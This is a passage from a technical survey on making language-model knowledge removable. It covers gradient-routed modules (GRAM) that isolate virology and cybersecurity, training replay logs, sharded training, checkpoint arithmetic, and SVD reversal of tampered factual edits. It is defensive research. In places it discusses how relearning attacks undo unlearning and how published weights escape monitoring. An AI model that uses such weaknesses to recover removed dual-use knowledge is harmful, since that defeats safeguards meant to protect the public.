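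Some knowledge still leaks into the shared weights when labels are missing. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the remaining weights learned about as much Spanish from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, a leak of 0.7%. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest in this test had only 64 million weights.

### How GRAM trains its modules

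In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the approach to several removable abilities in one model, using a method they call gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a block that transforms the vector for each token separately. GRAM keeps a full-size MLP as the core and puts a smaller one beside it for every specialised subject. If h_in is the vector that enters the block, the output is

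h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the core, the other Es are the auxiliary modules, and each m is 1 (on) or 0 (off). The core is always on. If the auxiliary modules are virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, in that order, the settings 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 turn on only the core and virology. To remove virology as well, the developer changes the second number to 0, or deletes E₂ from the file so that nobody can switch it on again.

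As with an unmerged LoRA adapter, the removable part is a separate term in a sum. But a LoRA adapter's base is frozen, whereas GRAM's core learns at the same time as the modules, so each could come to depend on the other. Two probabilities control this:

| Text in the batch | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| General | Core; with probability p_cr, also one random module | All the parts in use |
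| Virology | Core and virology module | Virology module always; core with probability p_as |

If p_as is 0, only the virology module learns from virology text. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes this strict form of GRAM. But in the main experiment p_as was 0.5, so the shared weights also learned from about half of the virology batches. The other probability, p_cr, trains the core to work both with and without a module.

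### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure removal with the compute ratio, which compares a modified model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data. They find the training step at which the baseline had the same loss as the modified model, and divide that step's number by the baseline's total number of steps.

Suppose the baseline trains for 100,000 steps and its loss on virology falls from 3.33 at step 60,000 to 3.16 at the end. A modified model with a loss of 3.33 has a compute ratio of 0.6, but its loss is only 5% higher than the baseline's final loss, because late in training a large amount of compute reduces the loss only slightly. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the model has kept 60% of its virology knowledge.

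After removal, a fairer target than a ratio of zero is the ratio of a model trained on filtered data. A model trained without virology papers still learns English and some general science, which help it predict them.

In experiments on children's stories, raising p_as from 0 to 1 let the core learn more from specialised text, which improved the whole model but made removal less effective. The compute ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 on the topics the model was meant to keep, and from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics. When p_cr was 0, the core scored 0.98 on general stories with every module off, but 0.87 with one on. At moderate values of p_cr, both scores were about 0.93. At 1, the core relied on the modules and scored only 0.79 without them.

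### Modules, adapters, filtering and later unlearning

The main experiment used models with 800 million weights. The general training text contained 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers. Another 160 million tokens covered the four specialised domains, about 40 million each. Lisp served as a harmless stand-in for specialised or proprietary code. The general text included scientific papers in the same format as the virology papers, so if a model without the virology module did badly on those, the reason could not be that it had never seen a scientific paper.

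Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with several alternatives. For data filtering, they trained five models, one on the general text alone and four on the general text plus one domain each. For the LoRA branches, they trained a base on the general text and then an adapter for each domain. They also fine-tuned a full copy of that base for each domain. MaxEnt, the unlearning method, starts from a finished model and trains it to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set.

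GRAM and the LoRA branches roughly matched filtering's results on general text, retained domains and removed domains, but filtering needed five times as much training compute. The full fine-tuned copies did about as well but took up far more storage. MaxEnt did worst, because a relearning test with 512 passages from each removed domain undid most of its effect.

An earlier experiment on a model with 26 million weights shows the same pattern in exact figures. The model was trained on two million children's stories covering 48 topics, four of them removable. The table gives compute ratios, so a good method scores high in the first two columns of figures and low in the last two.

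| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA branches | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuned copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The LoRA branches seem to remove topics best, but they were also clearly worse at general stories, so part of their low score on removed topics probably reflects a weaker model. Alien encounters were one of the removable topics. The GRAM model was given a story about a boy who hears a strange whirring outside his home. It continued the story with the boy meeting a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and seeing tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

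The good result for LoRA depends on the researchers having trained the base model without any of the four specialised datasets, so that deleting the virology adapter left a model without that knowledge. If they had attached the same adapter to an ordinary model already trained on the virology papers, deleting it would have removed only what the adapter added. The LoRA branches, like GRAM, therefore require the developer to separate the virology from the general text before pretraining. The architecture of the removable part seems to matter much less. The results hardly changed when Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and the branches' adapters as small MLPs.

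### Training with half the labels missing

With complete labels, GRAM has no clear advantage over LoRA branches in removing knowledge. But nobody has complete labels for billions of web pages, so Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels and repeated the test with a model of 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general, while GRAM switched on every module for it and trained them all along with the rest of the model.

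On the removed domains, GRAM's compute ratio was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both alternatives. It did slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. Filtering failed because half of the specialised text had gone straight into the shared weights. To get this result, the researchers had to shrink each GRAM module from about 10% of the ordinary MLP to 1.25%.

Cloud and colleagues had already proposed an explanation, which they call absorption. The virology module first learns about viruses from labelled papers. It then helps to predict unlabelled virology papers, which leaves less error for the shared weights to learn from. Shilov and colleagues found some support for this in the gradients, since unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the weights reserved for Spanish. But Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, did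 not see such a strong separation in exploratory tests, and Roland and colleagues have not tested the explanation directly.

This experiment also left out a random half of the labels. A real classifier is more likely to miss a particular kind of document, such as forum posts that describe laboratory methods in everyday words. If it labels none of these posts, the virology module may not learn enough from the labelled papers to absorb the posts' content.

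### Switching on several modules at once

Some users might need virology and cybersecurity together. With GRAM, virology performance stayed the same when the researchers also switched on the other three modules. When they added all four LoRA adapters together, performance fell in every domain. A single training run with four GRAM modules therefore gives 16 usable combinations, while filtering would need a separate run for each.

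GRAM managed this even though, with full labels, it had never trained with more than one module switched on. Roland and colleagues say they don't have a clear explanation. One possibility is that p_cr helps, because during training on general text the core often has to work with an irrelevant module switched on, whereas each LoRA adapter trains alone.

A module's strength is adjustable, as in LARA. When the researchers gradually raised the strength, m, from 0 to 1, the model's performance in the module's domain rose steadily, and its performance on general text did not change.

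### Larger models

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and increased the training text in proportion. At each size they kept virology and removed the other three domains. GRAM and the LoRA branches stayed close to filtering at every size. Larger models fell further behind the baseline on the removed domains and recovered less in the relearning test. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also reports that filtering becomes more effective with scale, in models of up to 1.8 billion weights.

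These results are less reassuring than they look. The compute ratio compares each model with a baseline of its own size, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge in a plain summary of the work that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The relearning test used half a million tokens per domain at every size, which is about 22% of a domain's training text for the smallest model but 0.2% for the largest, so the attack was relatively weaker on bigger models. The researchers also trained the two largest sizes only once each.

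At 5 billion weights, GRAM's score on virology jumped above the trend, probably because of a change in the training software. Large models are trained by splitting each batch into pieces and adding up the gradients. In the smaller GRAM runs, this diluted the modules' updates with gradients from general text, so the researchers compensated by sampling the specialised text three or four times as often. For the largest model, they fixed the dilution but kept the extra sampling. A check at 200 million weights supports this explanation. Without extra sampling, the fix raised the score on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the score on removed ones. The jump is therefore not evidence that GRAM retains knowledge better in larger models.

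### What could still go wrong

The biggest difficulty is knowledge that belongs to two subjects. Much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. If the developer puts that biology in the virology module, removing the module makes the model worse at medicine, but if it stays in the core, the model still has it after the module is removed. Roland and colleagues accept that some abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly by any method, and filtering has the same problem. Their evaluations measure only how well a model predicts text, which is a good general guide to ability but doesn't show whether someone could still get dangerous help from the model.

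Nobody has shown that GRAM's separation survives post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions. That stage could blur the separation or reinforce it. Ward and colleagues used gradient routing successfully in post-training to collect unwanted behaviour in a sacrificial adapter, which they then deleted. They tested models of up to 32 billion weights, and in some settings the method failed to remove the behaviour or weakened the wanted skill. But they started from pretrained models without GRAM modules.

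Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM with the company AE Studio, has not used it in any production model and says it is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues expect that using it in production would take considerable work and add complexity that developers might not want.

A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge for itself, or learn it from documents that a user supplies. When a reader raised this objection on LessWrong, a forum where Roland and colleagues had posted their summary, the reply was that filtering has the same weakness and is still worth doing. According to the reply, a company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for users who feed it large amounts of virology, and those users need far more effort and compute than if the model already knew the subject. Monitoring doesn't help with published weights, since nobody monitors a model running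 on someone else's computer. The extra work also shrinks as models get better at reasoning from a few documents. Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to be vulnerable in the same way, and recommend it as one safeguard among several.

### Choosing what to separate before training

GRAM's developers had to choose the four domains before training began. If they had later wanted to remove chemistry, there would have been no chemistry module to delete. GRAM still worked with 20 removable topics in the children's stories, but each topic needs its own label and module, so GRAM won't help with a request to delete one person's records.

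In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) describe a design for much smaller removals. They trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles and made each article separately removable. Every layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. For each article, a random number generator seeded with the article's title picks 100 neurons from the pool. Details specific to an article tend to collect in its 100 neurons, because few other articles disturb them there.

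When the researchers switched off an article's neurons, the model lost the facts found only in that article and kept those also found in others, much like a model retrained without that article. Two standard unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates. Removal requests still have to match the units chosen beforehand, here whole articles, so a person mentioned in 40 articles could not have only their own details removed from each.

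Switching an article off, like deleting a key in SoLA, leaves its numbers in the file. If the article contains private data, the developer would want to erase those numbers. Ghosal and colleagues suggest doing this by permanently setting the article's neurons to zero, but their experiments tested only the switch. If each article uses 100 of 8,000 neurons, about seven in ten of the other articles would share at least one neuron with the erased one. Most of those would lose only one or two of their 100 neurons, which may do little harm, but the damage would add up over thousands of deletions.

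GRAM's modules don't overlap, so a developer can delete one without taking anything from the others. This makes GRAM better suited to a few broad subjects that the developer already expects to restrict, especially before publishing a model's weights. A retrievable filter also needs its hook before a doctor implants it, but the doctor already knows which object may have to come out. A developer has to guess before pretraining which subjects may need to be removed, and anything outside the chosen categories ends up in the shared weights.

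## Removing a change from shared weights with saved records

Full fine-tuning, unlearning and many factual edits alter weights that the rest of the model also uses, so there is no adapter to switch off and no module to delete. A developer can still remove such a change if it saved the right records. (Without them it has only the edited model to work from, which is harder.)

| What the developer saved | What it can do | Result |
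|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from before the change | Load it | Exact, but loses everything learned since |
| Difference the change made to the weights | Subtract it | Reliable only if no later change built on it |
| Checkpoint and a full log of the training | Repeat the training without the unwanted data | Exact, and keeps later learning |
| Checkpoint and the unwanted data | Estimate the data's effect and subtract that | Approximate |

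### Going back to a checkpoint

Loading a checkpoint restores every weight exactly, but the developer has to have saved one. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* that there is no efficient way to calculate what a single training example did to the weights, so nobody can run the training backwards to find the earlier model.

If training will continue from the checkpoint, the file must also include the state of the optimizer, the part of the software that turns gradients into weight updates. A common optimizer, AdamW, keeps running averages of past gradients, so two models with identical weights but different averages would have different weights after the next update.

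Restoring the checkpoint also erases everything the model learned after it. In the earlier example of a January fine-tuning and a February edit, the New Year checkpoint has neither. The company could load it and make the February edit again, which is probably the best solution when so little has happened since. After months of further training, repeating the later work takes about as much effort as it did the first time.

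### Subtracting a recorded difference

*OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that saves the change each factual edit makes to the weights. To cancel an edit, it subtracts that change. If someone edits the same fact again, it first subtracts the old change, so the weights never hold two versions of the fact. It can also add an old change back, for example when a former president returns to office. When three users edited the same fact in turn, the prototype took 10 seconds on a model with 6 billion weights, compared with 26 seconds for three ordinary edits.

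Zhang and colleagues say that subtraction removes the earlier edit perfectly. Apart from rounding errors, this is true of the most recent edit, but subtraction can go wrong once other edits have followed. They compared their system with other editing methods, not with a model that had never received the edit.

Suppose a weight is 2. Edit A raises it to 3, so the software records a difference of 1. Edit B needs the weight to be 5, so it adds 2. If the developer now subtracts edit A, the weight becomes 4 instead of 5, because edit B would have added 3 if edit A had never been made. Edit B depends on edit A in the same way that an adapter trained with a temporary patch switched on depends on that patch.

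Real editing methods behave similarly. They measure the gap between what a layer produces now and what it should produce for the new answer, then change the weights to close it. *BetaEdit* (2026) points out that when the gap is zero, no edit occurs. So if edit A already produces the answer that edit B was meant to give, the recorded difference for B is zero, and subtracting A removes the effect of both edits.

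Some newer methods deliberately make edits depend on each other. *BetaEdit* uses the keys of all earlier edits (the vectors that represent the edited facts) to calculate each new edit, so that it disturbs the old ones less. If the developer subtracts an early edit, the later ones still have the form that was meant to protect it. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) also carries earlier edits forward, to match the result of making them all in one batch. This suggests that a better way to remove an edit is to go back to the original weights and recompute the batch without it. Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each edit its own adapter.

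Later changes that build on an edit can make it harder to remove, a little like tissue growing around an implanted filter. But frozen weights don't change with time, so the number of later updates is a better guide to the difficulty of removal than how long the edit has been in place.

Ordinary training has the same problem in an extreme form, because every update starts from the weights that the previous one left. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2021 method called amnesiac unlearning, which saves the updates from any data that might need to be removed and later subtracts them. For Pythia 2.8B, an open research model with about 2.8 billion weights, saving all the updates from one 53-minute training run would take about 7 terabytes at two bytes per weight. A log with enough detail to repeat that run takes 4.1 megabytes.

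### Replaying training without the unwanted data

To replay training, the developer loads a checkpoint from before the unwanted data first appeared and repeats the training from there without that data. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) did this precisely enough to reproduce a reference model bit for bit.

A list of the remaining examples isn't enough to determine the final weights, which also depend on the order and grouping of the examples, the random numbers the software used, the learning rate (the size of each step) and even the order in which the processor added numbers together. Abdullah X's software therefore keeps an execution log during the original training. For each small group of examples, the log has a 32-byte record with the random seed, the learning rate and the number of the weight update the group contributed to. A separate file lists the examples in each group,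 in order.

1. The software finds the first update that any unwanted example influenced and loads the latest checkpoint from before it.
2. It makes a new copy of the training data that leaves out the unwanted examples.
3. It repeats the logged training with the same order, seeds and learning rates. Where an unwanted example used to be, it inserts a dummy text with a weight of zero, so that the model learns nothing from it.
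4. If all the examples behind an update were unwanted, it skips that update.

The zero-weight slots keep every other example in its original place. They work because the software adds up the examples' contributions instead of averaging them. Suppose four examples contribute 2, 4, 6 and 8 to an update, and the last one must be removed. The sum falls from 20 to 12, and the other three contribute what they did before. With an average, their contributions would be divided by three instead of four.

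Skipping empty updates matters because AdamW can change the weights even when there is nothing new to learn. Its running averages of past gradients still move them in the old direction, and its weight decay shrinks them slightly at each step.

To check the result, Abdullah X trained a reference model with the unwanted examples set to zero, then replayed the training from the reduced copy of the data. For Pythia 2.8B, he removed a random 5% of the data (1,013 of 20,256 examples). All 2,775,208,960 elements of the model matched the reference, as did the optimizer state. He got the same result with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, after removing 400 of 4,000 examples from TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The reference run and the replay shared most of their code, so a bug in that code could have affected both undetected.

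"Exact" here means that the restored weights match those from one particular reference training run. A developer could also train without the unwanted examples by removing them and moving the rest up to fill the gaps. In all four tests on a smaller Pythia model, this gave different weights, though neither result is wrong. A developer claiming exact restoration therefore first has to say which training run the restored model should match.

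The Llama test also shows that exact removal may hardly change a model's behaviour. The model's average probability for correct answers about the removed authors was 0.168 before the replay and 0.167 after it. The model had probably learned little about any of the authors, since its average for those who were kept was only 0.165, compared with 0.880 for a published model trained on them. The experiment is good evidence that replay can reproduce weights, but it provides little evidence about forgetting.

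The method doesn't work on a model trained without such a log. Abdullah X tested it only on single graphics processors, with the same software and settings for both runs. Developers train large models on thousands of processors at once, which makes it harder to repeat every addition in the same order. The file of example identifiers remains after the examples are gone, so the identifiers shouldn't contain people's names.

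### Why scattered deletions need almost a full replay

The log takes up little space, but the replay can take nearly as long as the original training. For Pythia 2.8B, the original training took 3,183 seconds and the replay took 3,136.

Replay has to start before the first unwanted example. Unwanted examples at k random positions divide the run into k + 1 stretches of equal average length. Replay can skip only the first stretch, so on average it must repeat k/(k + 1) of the run.

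| Unwanted examples at random positions | Expected share of training to replay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 20 | 95.2% |
| 203 | 99.5% |
| 1,013 | 99.9% |

These figures assume that the model saw each example once and that the developer has a checkpoint from just before the first unwanted one. In practice the nearest checkpoint is usually earlier, so the developer has to replay more of the run. Training repeatedly on the same data also increases the replay. If a model goes through its data five times, even a single unwanted example first appears in the first fifth of the run, so the developer has to replay 90% of the run on average.

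Replay takes much less computation if the unwanted examples all come late in training. When Abdullah X removed 203 examples from the later part of the smaller Pythia run, he could start at update 750 of 1,266 and repeat only 41% of the training. A developer that expects requests to delete certain data should therefore train on that data last.

Handling several requests together also saves computation, but the earliest requests have to wait. Nine separate replays would take about 4.5 times as much computation as the original run, on average, while one replay for all nine would take 0.9 times as much. Abdullah X has not tested a series of requests on the same model.

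### Sharded training

In 2019, Bourtoule and colleagues had already found a way to limit retraining. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. If someone asks the developer to delete an example, only the model trained on the shard containing it needs retraining. Each model learns its shard in slices, one after another. The developer saves a checkpoint before adding each slice, so retraining can start from the last checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the deleted example.

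With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the savings depended heavily on the task and the number of requests:

| Task | Deletion requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times | Less than 2 points |
| Photographs of house numbers | 18 | 2.45 times | Less than 2 points |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 categories | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

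The loss on ImageNet was large because each model was trained on too little data for a hard task. Starting from models already trained on other images reduced the loss to about 2 points.

Scattered requests are a problem here too. Eight random requests affect about 7 of the 20 shards on average, and 39 affect about 17. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding no longer saves time once there are about three requests per shard, by which point nearly every model needs retraining.

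*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey from July 2026, calls SISA's overhead prohibitive for large language models. A developer would have to run many separate models, each trained on only a small part of the data, for every answer.

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, reduce this burden by making only the fine-tuning data removable. Their method, S3T, adds LoRA adapters to a pretrained model and trains them in sequence on slices of that data. The adapter in the top layer trains on slice 1, the one below it on slices 1 and 2, and so on, with the earlier adapters frozen. If someone deletes an example from slice 3, the software switches off the third adapter and all later ones. The first two were not trained on slice 3, so they can stay on, and the model needs no retraining.

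A deletion from slice 1 would switch off every adapter. The developer therefore trains several versions before release, each with the slices in a different order. With four slices, the orders might be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the 2-3-4-1 version still has slices 2, 3 and 4. If a deletion from slice 2 follows, the 3-4-1-2 version still has slices 3 and 4.

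Training this way did little harm to the models' abilities. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 2 13B scored 51.6% with S3T and 51.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. In an image-recognition test with 1,000 deletion requests, deletions took 2.8 times as long with SISA as with S3T, and 25 times as long with full retraining. However, the developer has to train the extra versions in advance.

S3T guarantees that the deleted example no longer influences the model, but like returning to an old checkpoint, it can also discard a lot of harmless data. If one customer's record in slice 1 must be deleted, the model loses everything else in slice 1 until the developer retrains it.

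### Why the order of training matters

Most existing models have neither an execution log nor shards. Their developers could try to unlearn the data using only the final weights and the forget set, but the result depends on when the model learned that data.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned copies of the same model on the same four datasets. They changed only the position in the training order of one dataset, which taught the model to refuse unsafe requests. Then they tried to remove that dataset's effects from every copy using the same unlearning procedure. Without that dataset, all the copies would have had the same training, so ideally unlearning would have left them alike. Instead, its effect on their mathematics test scores differed by more than 20 points between copies.

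The copies also forgot at different speeds. Gradient ascent trains a model to do worse on the forget set. On the Llama model with 8 billion weights, it lowered the log-probability of refusals by 14.9 when the model had learned them first and by only 2.9 when the model had learned them last. Recent data therefore takes the least computation to remove by replay but can be the hardest to remove by unlearning.

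For a simplified linear model, Yu and colleagues prove that the differences grow exponentially. Gradient ascent pushes a weight away from the value that fits the forget set, and the push gets stronger as the weight moves further away. If two models start 0.1 apart and each step widens the gap by 10%, they are 11.7 apart after 50 steps. The proof covers only methods that rely on gradients from the forget set, so it doesn't rule out better results for a developer with more information, such as an old checkpoint.

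### Estimating the data's effect from an older checkpoint

Developers often have old checkpoints because they save them in case training fails. Rezaei and colleagues use one to estimate what the unwanted data did, with a method they call Model State Arithmetic (MSA). They fine-tune the old checkpoint on the forget set, measure how its weights change, and subtract that change from the current model. They can also fine-tune the checkpoint on a sample of the retain set and add the resulting change, to protect what should stay:

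θ_new = θ − α(θ_f − θ₀) + β(θ_r − θ₀)

Here θ is the current model's weights and θ₀ is the old checkpoint's. Fine-tuning the checkpoint on the forget set gives θ_f, and fine-tuning it on the retain set gives θ_r. The developer chooses α and β by trying several values on held-out questions. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the checkpoint, 1.2 after fine-tuning on the forget set, and 1.7 in the current model. With α = 1 and no retain term, the new value is 1.7 − (1.2 − 1.0) = 1.5.

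The 0.2 is an estimate, because the same data may have moved the weight by a different amount in the original training. It should still be better than an estimate based on the current model, which has already been trained on the data and would change little if trained on it again. The older technique, which subtracts a change estimated from the current model (called a task vector), did worse in most of the tests.

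In one test, Rezaei and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, on all 200 TOFU authors and then tried to remove 20 of them. The reference model was trained on only the other 180. GPT-4o classified each answer as closest to the true answer, the reference model's answer or a wrong one.

| Method | True answer forgotten | Same answer as the reference | Other authors remembered |
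|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| MSA, checkpoint just before TOFU | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| MSA, checkpoint at 3,859 billion tokens | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| MSA, checkpoint at 2,207 billion tokens | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| MSA, checkpoint at 500 billion tokens | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Task vector from the current model | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| RMU, another unlearning method | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

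The model had seen about 4 trillion tokens before it was trained on TOFU. A checkpoint from slightly earlier worked as well as the last one, but using the oldest clearly damaged the model's knowledge of the other authors. RMU removed more of the targeted information and preserved more of the rest, but it often left the model refusing to answer questions about the removed authors. Rezaei and colleagues point out that such refusals can reveal whom the developer removed.

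Even the best version of MSA matched the reference model on fewer than half of the questions. That test may be too strict, because the reference model was trained without data on these authors, so its answers about them are made up. A second model trained without that data might well give different answers.

*RESTOR* (2024), a benchmark also led by Rezaei, comes closer to testing full removal because it measures whether the model regains the knowledge that a change destroyed. It trains a model on false statements about well-known subjects, and unlearning should then restore the correct answers. The table gives the percentage of 1,051 questions that each model answered correctly.

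| Model or method | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the false statements | 64.80 | 49.76 |
| After the false statements | 44.31 | 37.60 |
| MSA, nearest checkpoint | 63.95 | 47.80 |
| MSA, oldest checkpoint tested | 59.40 | 45.67 |
| Best of the other methods | 49.19 | 40.25 |

MSA recovered 96% of the lost accuracy on Llama and 84% on OLMo. Even with the OLMo checkpoint from 500 billion tokens, it recovered two thirds. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that false statements leave an unusually distinctive mark on the weights, so an old checkpoint is enough to identify it. *RESTOR* also found that a model recovers a fact more easily if it was originally confident about it.

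Old checkpoints did worse on MUSE-Books, in which a model is trained on 29 books and then has to forget four. MIN-K% measures how well an examiner can tell that the four books were in the training data. It was 1.00 before unlearning and 0.45 for the reference model, which was not trained on them. MSA scored 0.37 with the nearest checkpoint and 0.04 with the checkpoint from 2,207 billion tokens. Rezaei and colleagues count 0.04 as better than the reference, but a score that far below it is itself a trace of the removal, because the removed books now look less familiar than books the model was never trained on. That version also had about a third less knowledge of the other books than the reference model.

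In the test with false statements, the developer could have loaded the nearest checkpoint instead, because the model had learned nothing else since. In the TOFU and MUSE-Books tests, doing so would also have erased the authors or books that the model was meant to keep. None of the three tests included a later stage of training, so Rezaei and colleagues ran another in which Llama 3.2 1B learned TOFU and then 20 million tokens of web text. With a checkpoint from before TOFU, MSA made the model forget 83% of the true answers, the same as the reference, but with a checkpoint from after TOFU it managed only 73%. The checkpoint therefore needs to predate the unwanted data, and developers can be sure that it does only if they recorded when training on that data began. Twenty million tokens is also very little compared with the later training of a commercial model, so MSA may do worse in practice.

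MSA has a further disadvantage for private data, because the developer has to keep the records and train on them again to estimate their effect, whereas a replay needs only their identifiers.

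## Removing an edit when only the edited model is left

Suppose a company downloads a model from a public hosting site and later learns that the uploader had changed some of its facts. The company has no earlier checkpoint or training log, and it can't subtract the edits because nobody saved the differences. If the uploader started from a well-known open model, the company can download that model again. But the uploader may have fine-tuned the model before editing it and never published that version, in which case only the edited weights are left. An edited weight looks like any other number, so the company can't spot it the way a doctor can spot an unrecorded filter on an X-ray.

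The company may still be able to recover the old answers, because common editing methods leave a regular pattern in the weights.

### The pattern a ROME edit leaves

ROME (rank-one model editing), a method from 2022, changes a single matrix W in the MLP of one of the model's middle layers. It treats the matrix as a kind of lookup table. When the model reads the last token of a subject such as "Marie Curie", a vector s that represents her goes into the matrix, and the vector Ws that comes out carries facts about her. To make the model answer that she discovered krypton instead of radium, ROME searches for an output that would produce the new answer. It then changes the matrix so that s gives this output:

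W′ = W + uvᵀ

The term uvᵀ is a matrix containing the product of each entry of u with each entry of v. If u is (1, 2, −1) and v is (3, 5), its rows are (3, 5), (6, 10) and (−3, −5). The matrix is called "rank one" because every row is a multiple of v. For any input x, the edited matrix gives Wx + u(v·x). The number v·x is large when x resembles the vector for Marie Curie and should be close to zero otherwise, so most other facts stay the same.

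The company has only the sum, W′. A singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, which are its components:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The singular values σ give the size of each component, largest first. ROME's update has to be strong enough to override the old answer, so it may be among the first few components.

Youssef and colleagues, in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, measured how similar the update is to each component, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. In GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, the first component scored 0.98, so it consisted almost entirely of the edit. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, the first component scored 0.77 and the second 0.45. In Llama 3 8B, no component scored above 0.37, and several of the first few somewhat resembled the update.

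### Dropping the largest components

Their method reverses an edit by deleting the first k components and keeping the rest. It needs no training and no information about the edit. They tested it on 310 facts of 31 kinds, such as birthplaces and employers, with one ROME edit at a time. A reversal counted as successful if the model's next token matched the original model's.

| Model | Original answer back, one component dropped | Original answer back, best result | New answer still given at that point |
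|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87% | 94.5% (11 dropped) | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80.0% (14 dropped) | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 80.0% (15 dropped) | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 62.9% (13 dropped) | 26.1% |

The edit disappears more reliably than the old answer returns. On GPT-J, only 2.3% of the edits survived, but in about 18% of cases the model gave neither the new answer nor the original one. To see why, suppose the original matrix has 2 in the top left corner, 1 in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere, and an edit adds 9 to the bottom right. The edited matrix has two components, of sizes 10 and 2. Dropping the larger one removes the edit's 9 but also the original 1. The company has only their sum, so it can't separate them, and this method can't restore the original matrix exactly.

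The scoring compares only the first token of each answer, which makes it too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. One original model continued "David Beckham is a professional" with "soccer player" and the repaired one with "footballer", which counts as a failure. An edit had made Llama 3 continue a statement that the writer Concha Espina died at with "Melbourne". The original model gave "the age of 70" and the repaired one "the age of 88", which counts as a success even though the ages differ.

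A broader measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the probabilities that two models give to every possible next token, and is zero when those probabilities are identical. Dropping 15 components reduced the divergence between the edited and original models from 10.07 to 0.60 on Llama 3 and from 8.99 to 1.53 on Qwen2.5. The repaired Llama 3 also did as well as the edited one on six language tests, although Youssef and colleagues did not include the original model in that comparison.

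They could choose the best k because they had the original answers to check against, which the company doesn't. For ROME this hardly matters, since dropping 15 components gave within two points of the best result on all four models. For other methods it matters a great deal:

- MEND uses a separately trained network to calculate each edit. On GPT2-XL, dropping one component from each edited matrix brought back 74% of the original answers, but dropping three brought back only 20%.
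- MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers. The best results were 55% on Qwen2.5 with 33 components dropped and 75% on Mistral 7B with 54.
- AlphaEdit restricts each edit to directions that should disturb existing knowledge as little as possible, which also makes the edit less prominent. The best result on Llama 3 was 64%, and it took the removal of 2,162 components from each edited matrix, more than half of the total.

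The company would therefore have to find out or guess which method the uploader used.

Further training can remove edits, but how many is hard to predict. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that models lose edited facts during fine-tuning more readily than facts they already knew. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that LoRA fine-tuning reduced the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on Llama 2 from 93% to 50%, whereas full fine-tuning raised the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits on GPT2-XL by 3 points. These rates count surviving edits, so they don't show whether the old answers came back.

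### Why the old answer is still there

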